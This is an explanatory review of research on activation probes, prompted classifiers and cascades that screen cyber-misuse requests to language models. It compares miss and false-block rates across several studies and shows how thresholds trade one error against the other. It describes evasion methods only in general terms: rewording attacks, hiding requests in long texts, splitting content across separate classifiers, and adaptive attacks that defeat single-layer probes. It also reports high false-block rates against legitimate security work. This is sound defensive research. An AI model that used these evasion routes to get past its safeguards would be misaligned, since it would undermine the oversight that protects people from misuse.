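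On a broad test with further AdvBench requests and the harmless part of XSTest, these probes had an AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999. They caught 94 to 98 percent of the harmful requests and blocked at most 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. On the 70 matched pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the harmless partners. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B blocked all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

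Schwarz also fitted other probes to the same activations and the same AdvBench and Alpaca examples. The probe fitted with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels, made the opposite kind of error.

| Model | AUROC, broad test (mean difference) | AUROC, 70 pairs (mean difference) | Harmful / harmless requests blocked, mean difference | Harmful / harmless requests blocked, logistic regression |
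|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 / 69 | 37 / 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 / 69 | 44 / 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 / 57 | 35 / 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 / 68 | 47 / 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 / 48 | 30 / 2 |

The logistic probes rarely blocked legitimate work, but they missed between a third and more than half of the harmful requests. Two kinds of nonlinear probe also rarely blocked legitimate work but missed many harmful requests, in some cases catching as little as 20 percent. The broad test did not reveal either problem. On that test, the logistic probes caught 92 to 95 percent of the harmful requests and blocked none of the harmless ones, so a developer who relied on it could have chosen either kind of probe and expected it to work.

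The mean-difference probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93 percent of pairs. That doesn't produce a usable threshold, because a gate has to classify each request on its own, using the same threshold for every topic.

In an invented example, a probe scores a harmful malware request 5 and its harmless counterpart 4, and a harmful phishing request 3 and its harmless counterpart 2. The probe correctly scores the harmful request higher in each pair. But blocking both harmful requests requires a threshold below 3, which also blocks the harmless malware request. Letting both harmless requests pass requires a threshold of 4 or more, which also lets the harmful phishing request through.

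Write t for the average score of a pair, which reflects its topic, and m for the margin between its two members. The harmful request then scores t + m/2 and the harmless one t − m/2. Ranking within the pair is correct whenever m is positive, however small it is. If the margin is the same for all pairs, a single threshold can separate all harmful from all harmless requests only if

(highest t) − (lowest t) < m

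In the example, the topics are 2 points apart and the margin is 1, so no threshold works. A probe that responds strongly to topic and weakly to purpose has widely spread values of t and a small m.

To test whether a better threshold would have fixed the probes, Schwarz chose one using some of the matched pairs and applied it to the rest. The miss rate and the false-block rate still averaged 23 to 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results were similar on the three check sets. Across these 380 pairs, the original thresholds caught 84 to 100 percent of the harmful requests and blocked 47 to 100 percent of the harmless ones.

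By contrast, the same probes blocked almost none of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Many of those prompts use an alarming word in an innocent setting, while the harmless prompt in a matched pair is about a dangerous subject. Schwarz's probes seem to respond more to the overall subject than to single words. Wang and colleagues found 40 to 80 percent false alarms on XSTest with a different layer, different training data and a different way of combining tokens. A false-block rate measured for one probe on one collection is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another probe or collection.

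Classifiers that use only word or character counts did worse than the activation probes when the subject was held constant. Trained on the same examples, they reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the 70 pairs, which is close to guessing. The activations evidently gave the probes some information about the request beyond its words.

In a side experiment, Schwarz made two kinds of superficial changes to harmful requests without changing what they asked for. Of the requests that had triggered a probe on Qwen 2.5 32B, 37 percent no longer did after one kind of change and 33 percent after the other. The model itself could still pick out all of these requests as the more harmful of a pair. But the probe used only the first 64 tokens, and the altered requests were longer than that, so some of the misses may be due to text the probe never received.

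*The Entanglement Wall* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Schwarz, who has submitted it to the IEEE. No second person labelled the pairs. An automated judge agreed with 94 percent of the labels, but rated the two requests as having the same form in only 72 percent of its comparisons. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for the full pattern, while the results for the two Qwen models were mixed. The pairs cover ten categories of harm, are not specific to cybersecurity, and don't represent real traffic, so the percentages don't estimate how often a deployed cyber gate would fail.

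### What different training examples change

The defect lies partly in the training data, which developers can change. Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, using three of the models, and tested each probe on pairs it had not seen. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. With a threshold also chosen on the training pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate fell to between 4 and 11 percent. Each probe learned from only 56 pairs. Without any adjustment, the new probes still had an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on the two largest check sets.

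In terms of the two-input example, the activations contained information about purpose all along, but the original training examples did not require the probe to use it. A linear probe could make the distinction, since plain logistic regression did as well as the nonlinear methods.

The recovery may be partly due to how the pairs were made. When Schwarz trained classifiers on word and character counts from the matched pairs, they also reached an AUROC of about 0.955, and adding activation scores to text-based classifiers did not measurably improve them. The harmless requests must therefore share some wording that distinguishes them from the harmful ones. A probe may have learned this wording instead of the requests' purpose, in which case an attacker who wrote differently from the language models that drafted the pairs could still get through. The check sets don't rule this out, because their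 requests come from much the same process.

Probes trained on a larger and more varied set of requests did better, even without matched pairs. Schwarz used 3,008 reviewed requests from 43 categories and a fitting method that allows for how much activations normally vary in each direction. At a fixed threshold, these probes caught 87 to 97 percent of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13 to 26 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 69 to 99 percent blocked by the earlier probes. On the check sets, they blocked at most 14 percent of harmless requests, but the share of harmful requests they caught ranged from 56 to 91 percent. The data, the fitting method and the treatment of tokens all changed at once, so it isn't clear which of them caused the improvement.

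Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, changed only their probes' training data. The probes are meant to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Kale and Vishwanath first showed that a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without the model's activations.

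They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training set: the same conversations without the injection, and harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six open models, the false alarm rate fell from 41–80 percent to 4–27 percent on the injection-free conversations, and from 92–98 percent to 3–16 percent on the harmless injection-like text. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91 percent.

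These gains apply to types of application in the training data. In new types, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold. Prompt injection is also an easier problem in one respect, because the injected instruction is in the text, while a user's purpose may not be.

### When the text does not contain the purpose

In Schwarz's matched pairs, the two requests are for different things, so the text contains the difference the probe has to detect. But some legitimate and harmful requests are identical. For example, a penetration tester and a criminal hacker may both ask for a working exploit for the same published flaw.

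Schwarz expresses the difficulty as a function,

H = h(T, I, C)

where H is the correct label (harmful or harmless), T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, including the user's role, the target and any authorization. A text classifier receives only T. A probe receives activations, but the model computes those from T, so they can't contain any fact about the user that the text lacks. If two people send the same text in the same setting, the probe gives both the same score.

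This limits how accurate any text classifier can be. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit, and 50 of them are attackers. Blocking the request produces 950 false blocks, and allowing it produces 50 misses. More generally, if a share π of the people who send a certain text are attackers, the gate's error rate on that text is at least the smaller of π and 1 − π. Blocking half of the 1,000 requests at random doesn't help, because it would produce about 475 false blocks and 25 misses.

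With 950 legitimate users and 50 attackers, blocking is the better choice only if letting one attacker through does more harm than blocking 19 legitimate users. More training data can improve a developer's estimate of π, but it can't help the gate identify which of the 1,000 users are attackers.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the asymmetry problem and cites the lockout at Hugging Face as a preliminary example, since an incident responder and an attacker can submit the same exploit payload or attack command. The paper adds that the two don't necessarily make the same requests in practice. The Hugging Face responders had submitted the attacker's log with a recognizably defensive task. A classifier could not have identified the sender from the log alone, but it could have used the task as evidence that the request was defensive. Better training examples seem able to reduce false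 blocks of this kind, but a bare request for an exploit contains no such evidence.

Users can state who they are and what they have permission to do. This helps identify legitimate users only if attackers say it less often than they do. Suppose that 60 percent of the 950 legitimate users in the example mention their authorization and 30 percent of the 50 attackers falsely claim to have it. The group claiming authorization then contains 570 legitimate users and 15 attackers, a ratio of 38 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 among all users. But if the claim gets requests through the gate, attackers have a strong reason to make it. Once all 50 do, the ratio drops to about 11 to 1, and a user who claims authorization is more likely than the average user to be an attacker. That would fit the suggestion by Campbell and colleagues that models refuse such requests more often because attackers so often claim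 permission they don't have.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* also cites a study of web-vulnerability challenges in which stated benign intent was not a reliable basis for separating requests to refuse from requests to accept, because the framing could lead agents to treat a request as legitimate testing. The paper concludes that a claim of authorization can help sort requests but does not independently prove a user's role.

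Attackers can also leave out evidence of their purpose, such as a victim's name. A well-trained probe could learn to use that evidence when it is present. But if the attacker can get the same answer without it, the request no longer differs from a researcher's, and better training can't help the probe catch it. Sometimes the rest of the conversation reveals the purpose, for instance when an agent starts to work on a system that plainly belongs to someone else. Otherwise, a gate can distinguish the two users only with evidence from outside the text.

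## Can a better probe or a different threshold reduce both errors?

No probe can distinguish between two users who send the same text. For other requests, developers can change the probe's design, its training examples or its threshold. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested designs and thresholds for cyber probes on Gemini, and published error rates for 16 classifiers on nine test sets in January 2026. The better designs nearly eliminated misses on harmful requests inside very long texts, which had been a large share of the misses, and blocked few additional legitimate users. They helped much less with reworded requests. Moving the threshold reduced one type of error but increased the other.

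### The nine test sets

Four of the sets contain legitimate requests, and the other five contain attacks.

| Test set | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, short | Coding prompts unrelated to security | 33,132 |
| Ordinary traffic, long | Coding questions with whole code repositories attached | 812 |
| Hard negatives, short | Benign security requests that resemble attacks | 149 |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | Benign conversations about security | 61 |
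| Plain attacks | Short harmful requests | 431 |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests inside large bodies of code | 231 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that gradually become harmful | 259 |
| Known jailbreaks | Harmful requests combined with published jailbreaks | 17,108 |
| Rewritten attacks | The plain attacks in another form | 431 |

The paper doesn't give separate sizes for the hard negatives, and for some other sets it lists larger totals than the team seems to have used. So the sizes from 61 to 431 in the table are inferred from the published rates. For example, almost all the rates for short hard negatives are whole multiples of 1/149, such as 6.71 percent, which is 10 out of 149.

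Security experts chose and labelled the short hard negatives. They include questions about how a historical breach worked, requests to check code for vulnerabilities and questions from people on security training platforms. These prompts are milder than the attacker's log full of working commands that an incident responder might submit, so the set may understate how often a probe would block incident responders. The multi-turn hard negatives are synthetic conversations that develop like a gradual attack but never become harmful.

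For the rewritten set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each plain attack in another form. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so an automated judge compared the model's answer to the rewritten request with the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. A rewritten request counted as a successful attack only if its answer was at least as harmful.

The team trained the probes on only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The paper's overview also lists hard negatives as training data, but this breakdown has no separate line for them. The team kept long texts, jailbreaks and rewritten attacks out of the training set, so these tests measure how well a probe performs under distribution shift.

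### How a probe combines its token scores

All the probes use activations from a layer halfway through the model. They turn the activations of each token j into a score vⱼ, which is high if the token looks like part of an attack. The linear probe does this with a single list of weights, and the others first pass the activations through a small neural network. The designs differ mainly in how they combine the n token scores into one score for the text.

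- **Mean.** The probe takes the plain average of the token scores.
- **Attention.** The probe computes a second number sⱼ for each token and gives the token a weight of e^(sⱼ). The result is the weighted average (Σ e^(sⱼ)·vⱼ) / (Σ e^(sⱼ)), in which a few heavily weighted tokens can outweigh many others.
- **MultiMax.** The probe takes the highest token score and ignores the rest.
- **Rolling window.** The probe computes an attention-weighted average for every stretch of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages.

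The last three designs usually do this several times in parallel with different learned weights, and add up the results.

In this invented example, a long text contains a harmful request of 20 tokens that each score 5. All other tokens score −1, and the gate blocks texts that score above 0. The attention weights make each harmful token count 55 times as much as an ordinary one. The last row instead shows a harmless text with one stray token that scores 5 but has an ordinary attention weight.

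| Text | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The request in a text of 1,000 tokens | −0.9 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The request in a text of 900,000 tokens | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of them stray | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

With these numbers, the mean exceeds 0 only if harmful tokens make up more than a sixth of the text. Attention only delays the problem, because 900,000 ordinary tokens still outweigh 20 important ones. The rolling window avoids it because each token is weighted only against its nine neighbours, so the length of the text doesn't matter.

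The long texts in the study's ordinary traffic average more than 900,000 tokens, and the team built the long attacks in a similar way. The mean linear probe missed 229 of the 231 long attacks (99.13 percent), and the attention probe missed 87.88 percent. The rolling-window probe that the team selected for further experiments missed seven (3.03 percent).

Taking a maximum can also make a probe block more ordinary text, since every additional token is another chance for a stray high score. A MultiMax probe blocked 7.76 percent of the long ordinary texts, a version with twice as many parallel sets of weights blocked 82.14 percent, and the selected probe blocked 1.23 percent.

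According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* takes a weighted average of the scores from all its windows, with higher scores counting more. Google's probe uses only the highest window score.

Training on long texts can also solve the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34 percent of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe did almost as well after training only on short texts.

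### What the better designs gained

The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team used as a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. The column "Attention, MultiMax scoring" shows a probe the team trained with attention weights but scored by its highest-scoring token. AlphaEvolve, a search program that has a language model rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best, produced another of the probes. The last row combines the nine rates into one weighted error.

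| Test set | Mean linear | Attention | Rolling window (selected) | Attention, MultiMax scoring | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False blocks* | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.88% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 43.97% | 1.72% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 17.45% | 5.37% | 14.09% |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 70.49% | 6.56% | 19.67% |
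| *Misses* | | | | | | |
| Plain attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.35% | 9.74% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 0.0% | 4.76% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 2.70% | 32.05% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 0.8% | 11.28% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 3.94% | 27.61% | 20.65% |
| *Weighted error* | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 21.93% | 2.53% | 2.04% |

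Compared with the mean linear probe, the selected probe missed fewer attacks on all five sets and blocked fewer short hard negatives (10 of 149, down from 17). It blocked slightly more long ordinary texts and more multi-turn hard negatives (7 of 61, up from 5). On balance it reduced both errors, although part of the improvement may reflect a weak baseline. The team's training settings suited larger probes, and on a collection of public datasets its linear probe did worse than a plain logistic regression from earlier work.

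Almost none of the improvement applies to the 431 rewritten attacks. The mean linear probe missed 205 of them, the attention probe 187 and the selected probe 183. This is unsurprising, because rewording changes the token scores, and the combining rule only sets how much each score counts. If the scores depend more on wording than on purpose, averaging them better doesn't help much.

The attention probe with MultiMax scoring missed 17 of the rewritten attacks, by far the fewest in the table, largely because it blocked more of everything. It also blocked 43 of the 61 benign security conversations and 44 percent of the long ordinary texts.

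AlphaEvolve's probe is the best evidence that a different design can catch more reworded attacks without blocking more defensive work. It missed 119 rewritten attacks, 64 fewer than the selected probe, and blocked fewer hard negatives of both kinds. However, it missed almost five times as large a share of the known jailbreaks as the selected probe did. The team concluded that no method was best on all nine sets.

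AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. By its own measure, the search removed roughly half of the attention probe's error. The improvement on the final tests was smaller, and the team suspects that some of the early progress came from lucky training runs.

### How certain the rates are

The hard-negative sets are so small that the block rates measured on them are imprecise. By the usual formula for sampling error, 10 blocks among 149 requests are consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 12 percent. For 7 of 61 conversations, the range is about 6 to 22 percent. The estimated miss rate on rewritten attacks is more precise, with a range of about 38 to 47 percent. Even the 17,108 known jailbreaks provide less information than the same number of independent attacks would, because they are variations on a much smaller set of harmful requests.

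These ranges assume a fixed probe, but training starts from random weights, and different starting weights give a different probe. The team trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing between probes. The starting point mattered much less than the design, but for most designs, at least one rejected probe did clearly better on the test sets than the one kept.

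The team simulated the whole selection many times to see which differences would recur if it were repeated. The selected design had a lower weighted error than the mean linear design in every simulation, but a lower weighted error than AlphaEvolve's design in only 51 percent of them. The study therefore provides strong evidence that the newer designs are better than the old ones, but almost no evidence about which newer design is best. AlphaEvolve's advantage on rewritten attacks might also shrink or grow if the team trained both probes again.

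### Whose errors the threshold rule counts most

Each probe needs a threshold, and the team chose the one that minimized a weighted error on validation data. The errors published for the test sets match this formula:

E = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H) / 57

For the selected probe, the average false-block rate on the two sets of ordinary traffic (F) is about 1.0 percent, the average miss rate on the five attack sets (M) is 16.5 percent, and the average false-block rate on the two sets of hard negatives (H) is 9.1 percent. E is therefore about 2.6 percent.

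Kramár and colleagues weight one percentage point of false blocks on ordinary traffic as heavily as 10 points of misses or 25 points of false blocks on hard negatives. They explain that attacks are very rare in real traffic, so they almost never want to block an ordinary request but can accept an occasional block of a hard negative.

This weighting is reasonable for a company whose customers mostly don't work in security, but the customers who do will experience more of the errors. Suppose a lower threshold catches one more percentage point of attacks and doesn't affect ordinary traffic. Under the rule, the change is an improvement as long as false blocks on hard negatives rise by less than 2.5 points. A security company that used the same probe for its own analysts would probably choose different weights and get a different threshold.

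The paper does not make clear how much, if at all, the hard negatives influenced the threshold. Its overview lists validation data only for short ordinary traffic and short attacks, but an appendix gives validation counts for most of the other sets. If the overview is right, the weight of 2 affected only the reported test error.

The team first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. It published both sets of results, which show how a different threshold affects the selected design.

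| Test set | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *False blocks* | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Hard negatives, short | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| *Misses* | | |
| Plain attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks | 7.67% | 2.41% |
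| Rewritten attacks | 69.61% | 42.46% |

With the higher weight on misses, all five miss rates fell and all four false-block rates rose. The new setting caught 117 more of the 431 rewritten attacks, but it more than tripled the false-block rate on short hard negatives. Lowering the threshold of a fixed probe tends to move both rates this way, because it can only add blocks, both correct and false. Here the weights also influenced which of the 100 trained probes the team kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole change.

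A carefully chosen threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model, because the update changes the activations. If harmless prompts all score slightly higher, more of them exceed the old threshold, even though the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared ways to detect this problem. Checking the probe's ranking missed most of the damaging updates. A general test for changes in the data detected most of them but also raised an alarm on about half of the harmless updates. The most useful check was to run a trusted set of benign prompts through the updated model and estimate the false-block rate at the existing threshold. To protect defenders from false blocks, a developer could include hard negatives in that set.

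### What the rates mean for 100,000 security requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false-block rate can produce far more false blocks than correct ones. In a hypothetical example, a gate receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. All the harmful requests are reworded, and all the legitimate ones are as hard to classify as the study's short hard negatives.

The selected probe blocks about 6,700 of the 99,900 legitimate requests (6.71 percent). It misses 42.46 percent of the 100 harmful requests, so it blocks 58 and lets 42 through. Less than 1 percent of the blocked requests are harmful.

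| Probe | Legitimate requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 6,703 | 58 | 0.9% |
| Same design, misses weighted 1 | 2,008 | 30 | 1.5% |
| Attention, MultiMax scoring | 17,433 | 96 | 0.5% |

The probe that catches the most harmful requests also blocks the most legitimate ones. Moving from the second row to the first catches 28 more harmful requests but blocks about 4,700 more legitimate ones, or about 168 for each additional harmful request caught.

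In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the gate stops a share d of the harmful requests and a share f of the legitimate ones, then the share of blocks that are correct is

π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

Here π is 0.001, so legitimate requests make up most of the sum unless f is tiny. Better detection alone would barely help, because a probe that caught all 100 harmful requests at the same false-block rate would still be right in only 1.5 percent of its blocks. For half of the selected probe's blocks to be correct, it could block no more than 58 legitimate requests. That is a false-block rate of about 0.06 percent, less than a hundredth of the measured rate.

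The study's test set is also too small to confirm such a low rate. If a new probe blocked none of the 149 hard negatives, its actual false-block rate could still be as high as 2 percent. A developer would need to test more than 5,000 hard negatives, with no false blocks, to be reasonably sure the rate was below 0.06 percent.

Real security traffic would give different numbers. Much of it is probably easier to classify than the hard negatives, which would reduce false blocks. Not every attacker rewords a request, and if all 100 harmful requests were plain attacks, the selected probe would stop 91 of them. But incident responders and malware analysts may send material that is harder to classify than the study's hard negatives.

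### How far better training examples help

The false-block rate would have to fall a long way, and neither the new designs nor a new threshold reduced it enough. Training examples may matter more. Kale and Vishwanath built probes that detect instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They tested the effects of a better classifier and better data separately, measuring how well each probe ranked a conversation with a hidden instruction above the same conversation without it. A standard probe had a median AUROC of 0.87. A better classifier trained on the same data reached 0.92, and adding matched harmless examples raised this to 0.98.

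The better classifier still flagged most of the harmless conversations when it had only the standard training data, so most of the reduction in false alarms came from the new examples. The differences between the three versions did not show up on the standard test, because all of them scored close to 1.00 on it.

But the benefit may be limited to legitimate requests that resemble the new examples. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) added hard negatives to the training data of two detectors for the same kind of attack, both of which classify text and don't use activations. This removed false alarms on harmless inputs that were curated in a similar way and often followed a template. The false alarms remained on a set of 872 harmless inputs from outside sources, which are closer to real security-related traffic, no matter how many examples were added (from 100 to 419). Detection also became slightly worse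 in unfamiliar subject areas. The benchmark did not test training examples matched to the outside sources, which might have worked better.

This suggests that developers of a cyber probe should collect hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble misuse) from real defensive work, such as incident logs and malware reports, and test the probe on material from other organizations.

A developer can also change the text that the probe scores. David and Fomin found that adding their classification instruction helped both the single-token probe and the probes that combine many tokens. For attention, MultiMax and mean probes, AUROC rose by 0.4 to 4.5 points, averaged over several versions of the instruction. The best version depended on the probe.

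### Asking a language model about the doubtful cases

Prompted classifiers make different errors from probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 89 of the 431 rewritten attacks, fewer than half as many as the selected probe, but it blocked 21 of the 149 short hard negatives, while the probe blocked 10. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also blocked 10 hard negatives and missed 146 rewritten attacks.

Instructions to a prompted classifier act somewhat like a threshold. The team tried nine versions of the instructions, some adjusted after earlier mistakes, on short attacks and ordinary traffic. Some versions reduced misses and others reduced false blocks, but none did better than the original on both.

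Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade from the selected probe and a language model prompted to classify requests, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade passes requests that score below the lower threshold and blocks those that score above the upper one. The language model classifies the rest, so widening the gap between the thresholds sends it more requests.

The best version sent about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the figure is 3 percent in one appendix. It had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. Sending more cases to Flash increased the error, because the probe was right about some of the requests that Flash got wrong. Flash also gave better results than Pro at every cost.

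The cascade is therefore the study's best evidence that a developer can lower the weighted error without simply moving a threshold. The size of the gain is uncertain because most of the error ranges overlap and the team drew the curve of cost against error from the test data itself. A lower weighted error also doesn't necessarily mean that defenders benefited, because hard negatives have the smallest weight in the formula and their false-block rate can rise while the weighted error falls.

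The study covers only the text that users send. A gate that also scores the model's answer might catch some of the rewritten requests, because the answer has to contain the harmful material in some form. The published rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

Kramár and colleagues consider attackers who adapt to the gate a largely unsolved problem. All but one of the 16 classifiers missed more than 1 percent of the known, publicly available jailbreaks. The exception was the probe that blocked most of the benign security conversations. The team suspects that wrong labels explain some of these misses, but still concluded that "we are a long way from adversarial robustness in this domain". The rewritten set contains only one new version of each request, so an attacker who can keep trying would probably get through more often than the 42 percent miss rate on that set suggests.

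## What does a second layer add, and when do layers fail together?

A developer who adds a second safeguard has to decide whether to block a request when either safeguard flags it or only when both do.

Suppose each layer misses 20 percent of harmful requests and falsely blocks 10 percent of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. If either layer can block a request on its own, a harmful request passes only when both miss it, so the system misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of harmful requests. But a legitimate request has to get past both layers, so the system falsely blocks 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent of legitimate requests. If both layers must agree to block a request, the system falsely blocks only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of legitimate requests but misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent of harmful ones.

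Now suppose the second layer misses 80 percent of what the first one misses, perhaps because both learned the same attack vocabulary. If either layer can block on its own, the gate misses 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent, not much better than the 20 percent missed by one layer alone. The last column of the table assumes that false blocks overlap to the same degree.

| Arrangement | Misses / false blocks, independent errors | Misses / false blocks, 80% overlap |
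|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% |
| Either may block | 4% / 19% | 16% / 12% |
| Both must agree | 36% / 1% | 24% / 8% |

Even with independent errors, each arrangement lowers one error and raises the other. To lower both, the developer has to combine the layers' scores instead of their verdicts and then choose a new threshold. Assume that each layer's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for legitimate requests and on d for harmful ones. A layer with the error rates above has d ≈ 2.12. If the two layers' scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, averaging them gives a separation of

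d · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With ρ = 0, the separation rises to 3.00. A gate that still falsely blocks 10 percent then misses only 4 percent, and one that falsely blocks 5 percent misses 9 percent, so both errors are lower than before. With ρ = 0.9, the separation is only 2.18 and a gate that falsely blocks 10 percent misses 18 percent, while with ρ = 1 the second layer adds nothing.

A second layer reduces both false positives and false negatives only if it adds information that the first layer doesn't use. Two classifiers can meet this condition even when they process the same text, because each may use a part of it that the other ignores.

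### Activations at several depths

The model itself may provide different information, because it computes activations at dozens of depths. Liu, He and colleagues tested this idea in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a small probe at every depth of several open models, using the activations of the prompt's last token. For each model, they then selected five to eight depths whose probes were accurate but reacted differently to various rewordings, and trained one classifier, Sentinel, on the activations from all the selected depths.

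Some rewordings mainly reduced detection by probes at the deepest layers, and others by probes in the middle of the model. No single depth reliably detected all of them.

On three test collections, Sentinel caught between 76 and 99 percent of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and collection, and flagged no harmless ones. On the fourth, a collection of toxic and neutral texts, the paper's precision and recall figures imply that Sentinel flagged between 91 and 100 percent of the neutral texts. The paper reports an accuracy of about 84 percent there, but a classifier that flagged everything would have had the same accuracy, because about 84 percent of the texts are toxic.

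The training data may explain this. The harmful examples were 1,000 sexual prompts, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. A classifier trained on these could learn to flag anything that doesn't resemble a pleasant domestic scene. Combining more depths wouldn't correct that, because every depth had the same training examples.

Liu and colleagues also ran an automated attack that used full knowledge of the detector. It succeeded every time against a probe at a single depth, after 13 steps on average. It succeeded against Sentinel in at most 58 percent of cases, even with up to 500 steps, because changes that lowered the harm signal at one depth often raised it at another. The layers' separate miss rates would not have predicted this, because they don't measure whether a single text can pass at all depths at once, which is what matters against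 such an attacker.

A success rate of 58 percent is still high and hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that detection stays above 94 percent under adaptive attack. The attack failed in a further test where it also had to keep the model's activations close to those of a refusal, but a real attacker would have no reason to accept that restriction.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, provides better evidence for probing a model at several depths. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and set its threshold to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of the harmful exchanges in a fixed set of jailbreaks. Probes that used fewer layers missed more at the same flag rate on ordinary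 conversations.

Neither team tested its probes on cyber requests or on legitimate security work. A malware analyst's prompt may well look suspicious at every depth.

### The answer and the whole exchange

A gate can also score the model's answer. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) proposes a response-time probe for attacks that make a harmful request look harmless until the model begins to reply. After the model writes five tokens, a linear probe scores the average of their activations at one depth. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system replaces the answer with a refusal.

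No reliable error rates exist for this design. In a notice dated November 2026, Mitra reports that mistakes in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, including those for the response-time probe.

The notice exempts the paper's theoretical argument, which concerns gates that measure, at a single depth, how closely a text's activations resemble those of harmless texts. Such a gate cannot stop an attack whose activations fall within the harmless range, however often it repeats the check. This is almost true by definition, and it does not show how often attackers can produce such activations. Similar reasoning applies to the response-time probe, which is also a linear classifier at one depth. Any advantage it has would have to come from evidence in the answer that is not in the prompt.

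Cunningham and colleagues have data on whether a classifier should evaluate the request and the answer together. The older system they tested used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers could get past it by dividing or disguising the harmful content so that neither classifier had enough context to detect it. The team replaced both with an exchange classifier, which first evaluates the request and then keeps evaluating the answer in the context of the request as the model writes.

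The team paid outside testers to attack both systems and counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. The team had set both systems to refuse 0.1 percent of the same ordinary conversations, so the lower rate did not come from a lower threshold. But two successes are too few for a precise rate, and the two systems protected different models.

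Scoring an answer while the model writes it creates more chances for false blocks, because a high score at any token can stop the answer. The training labels also fit this task poorly, because each exchange has only one label, so an exchange that turns harmful halfway through is labeled harmful from its first word.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with both problems in the way they trained their probe. They averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z_t at token t, and weighted the error at that token by

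e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z) over all tokens in the exchange)

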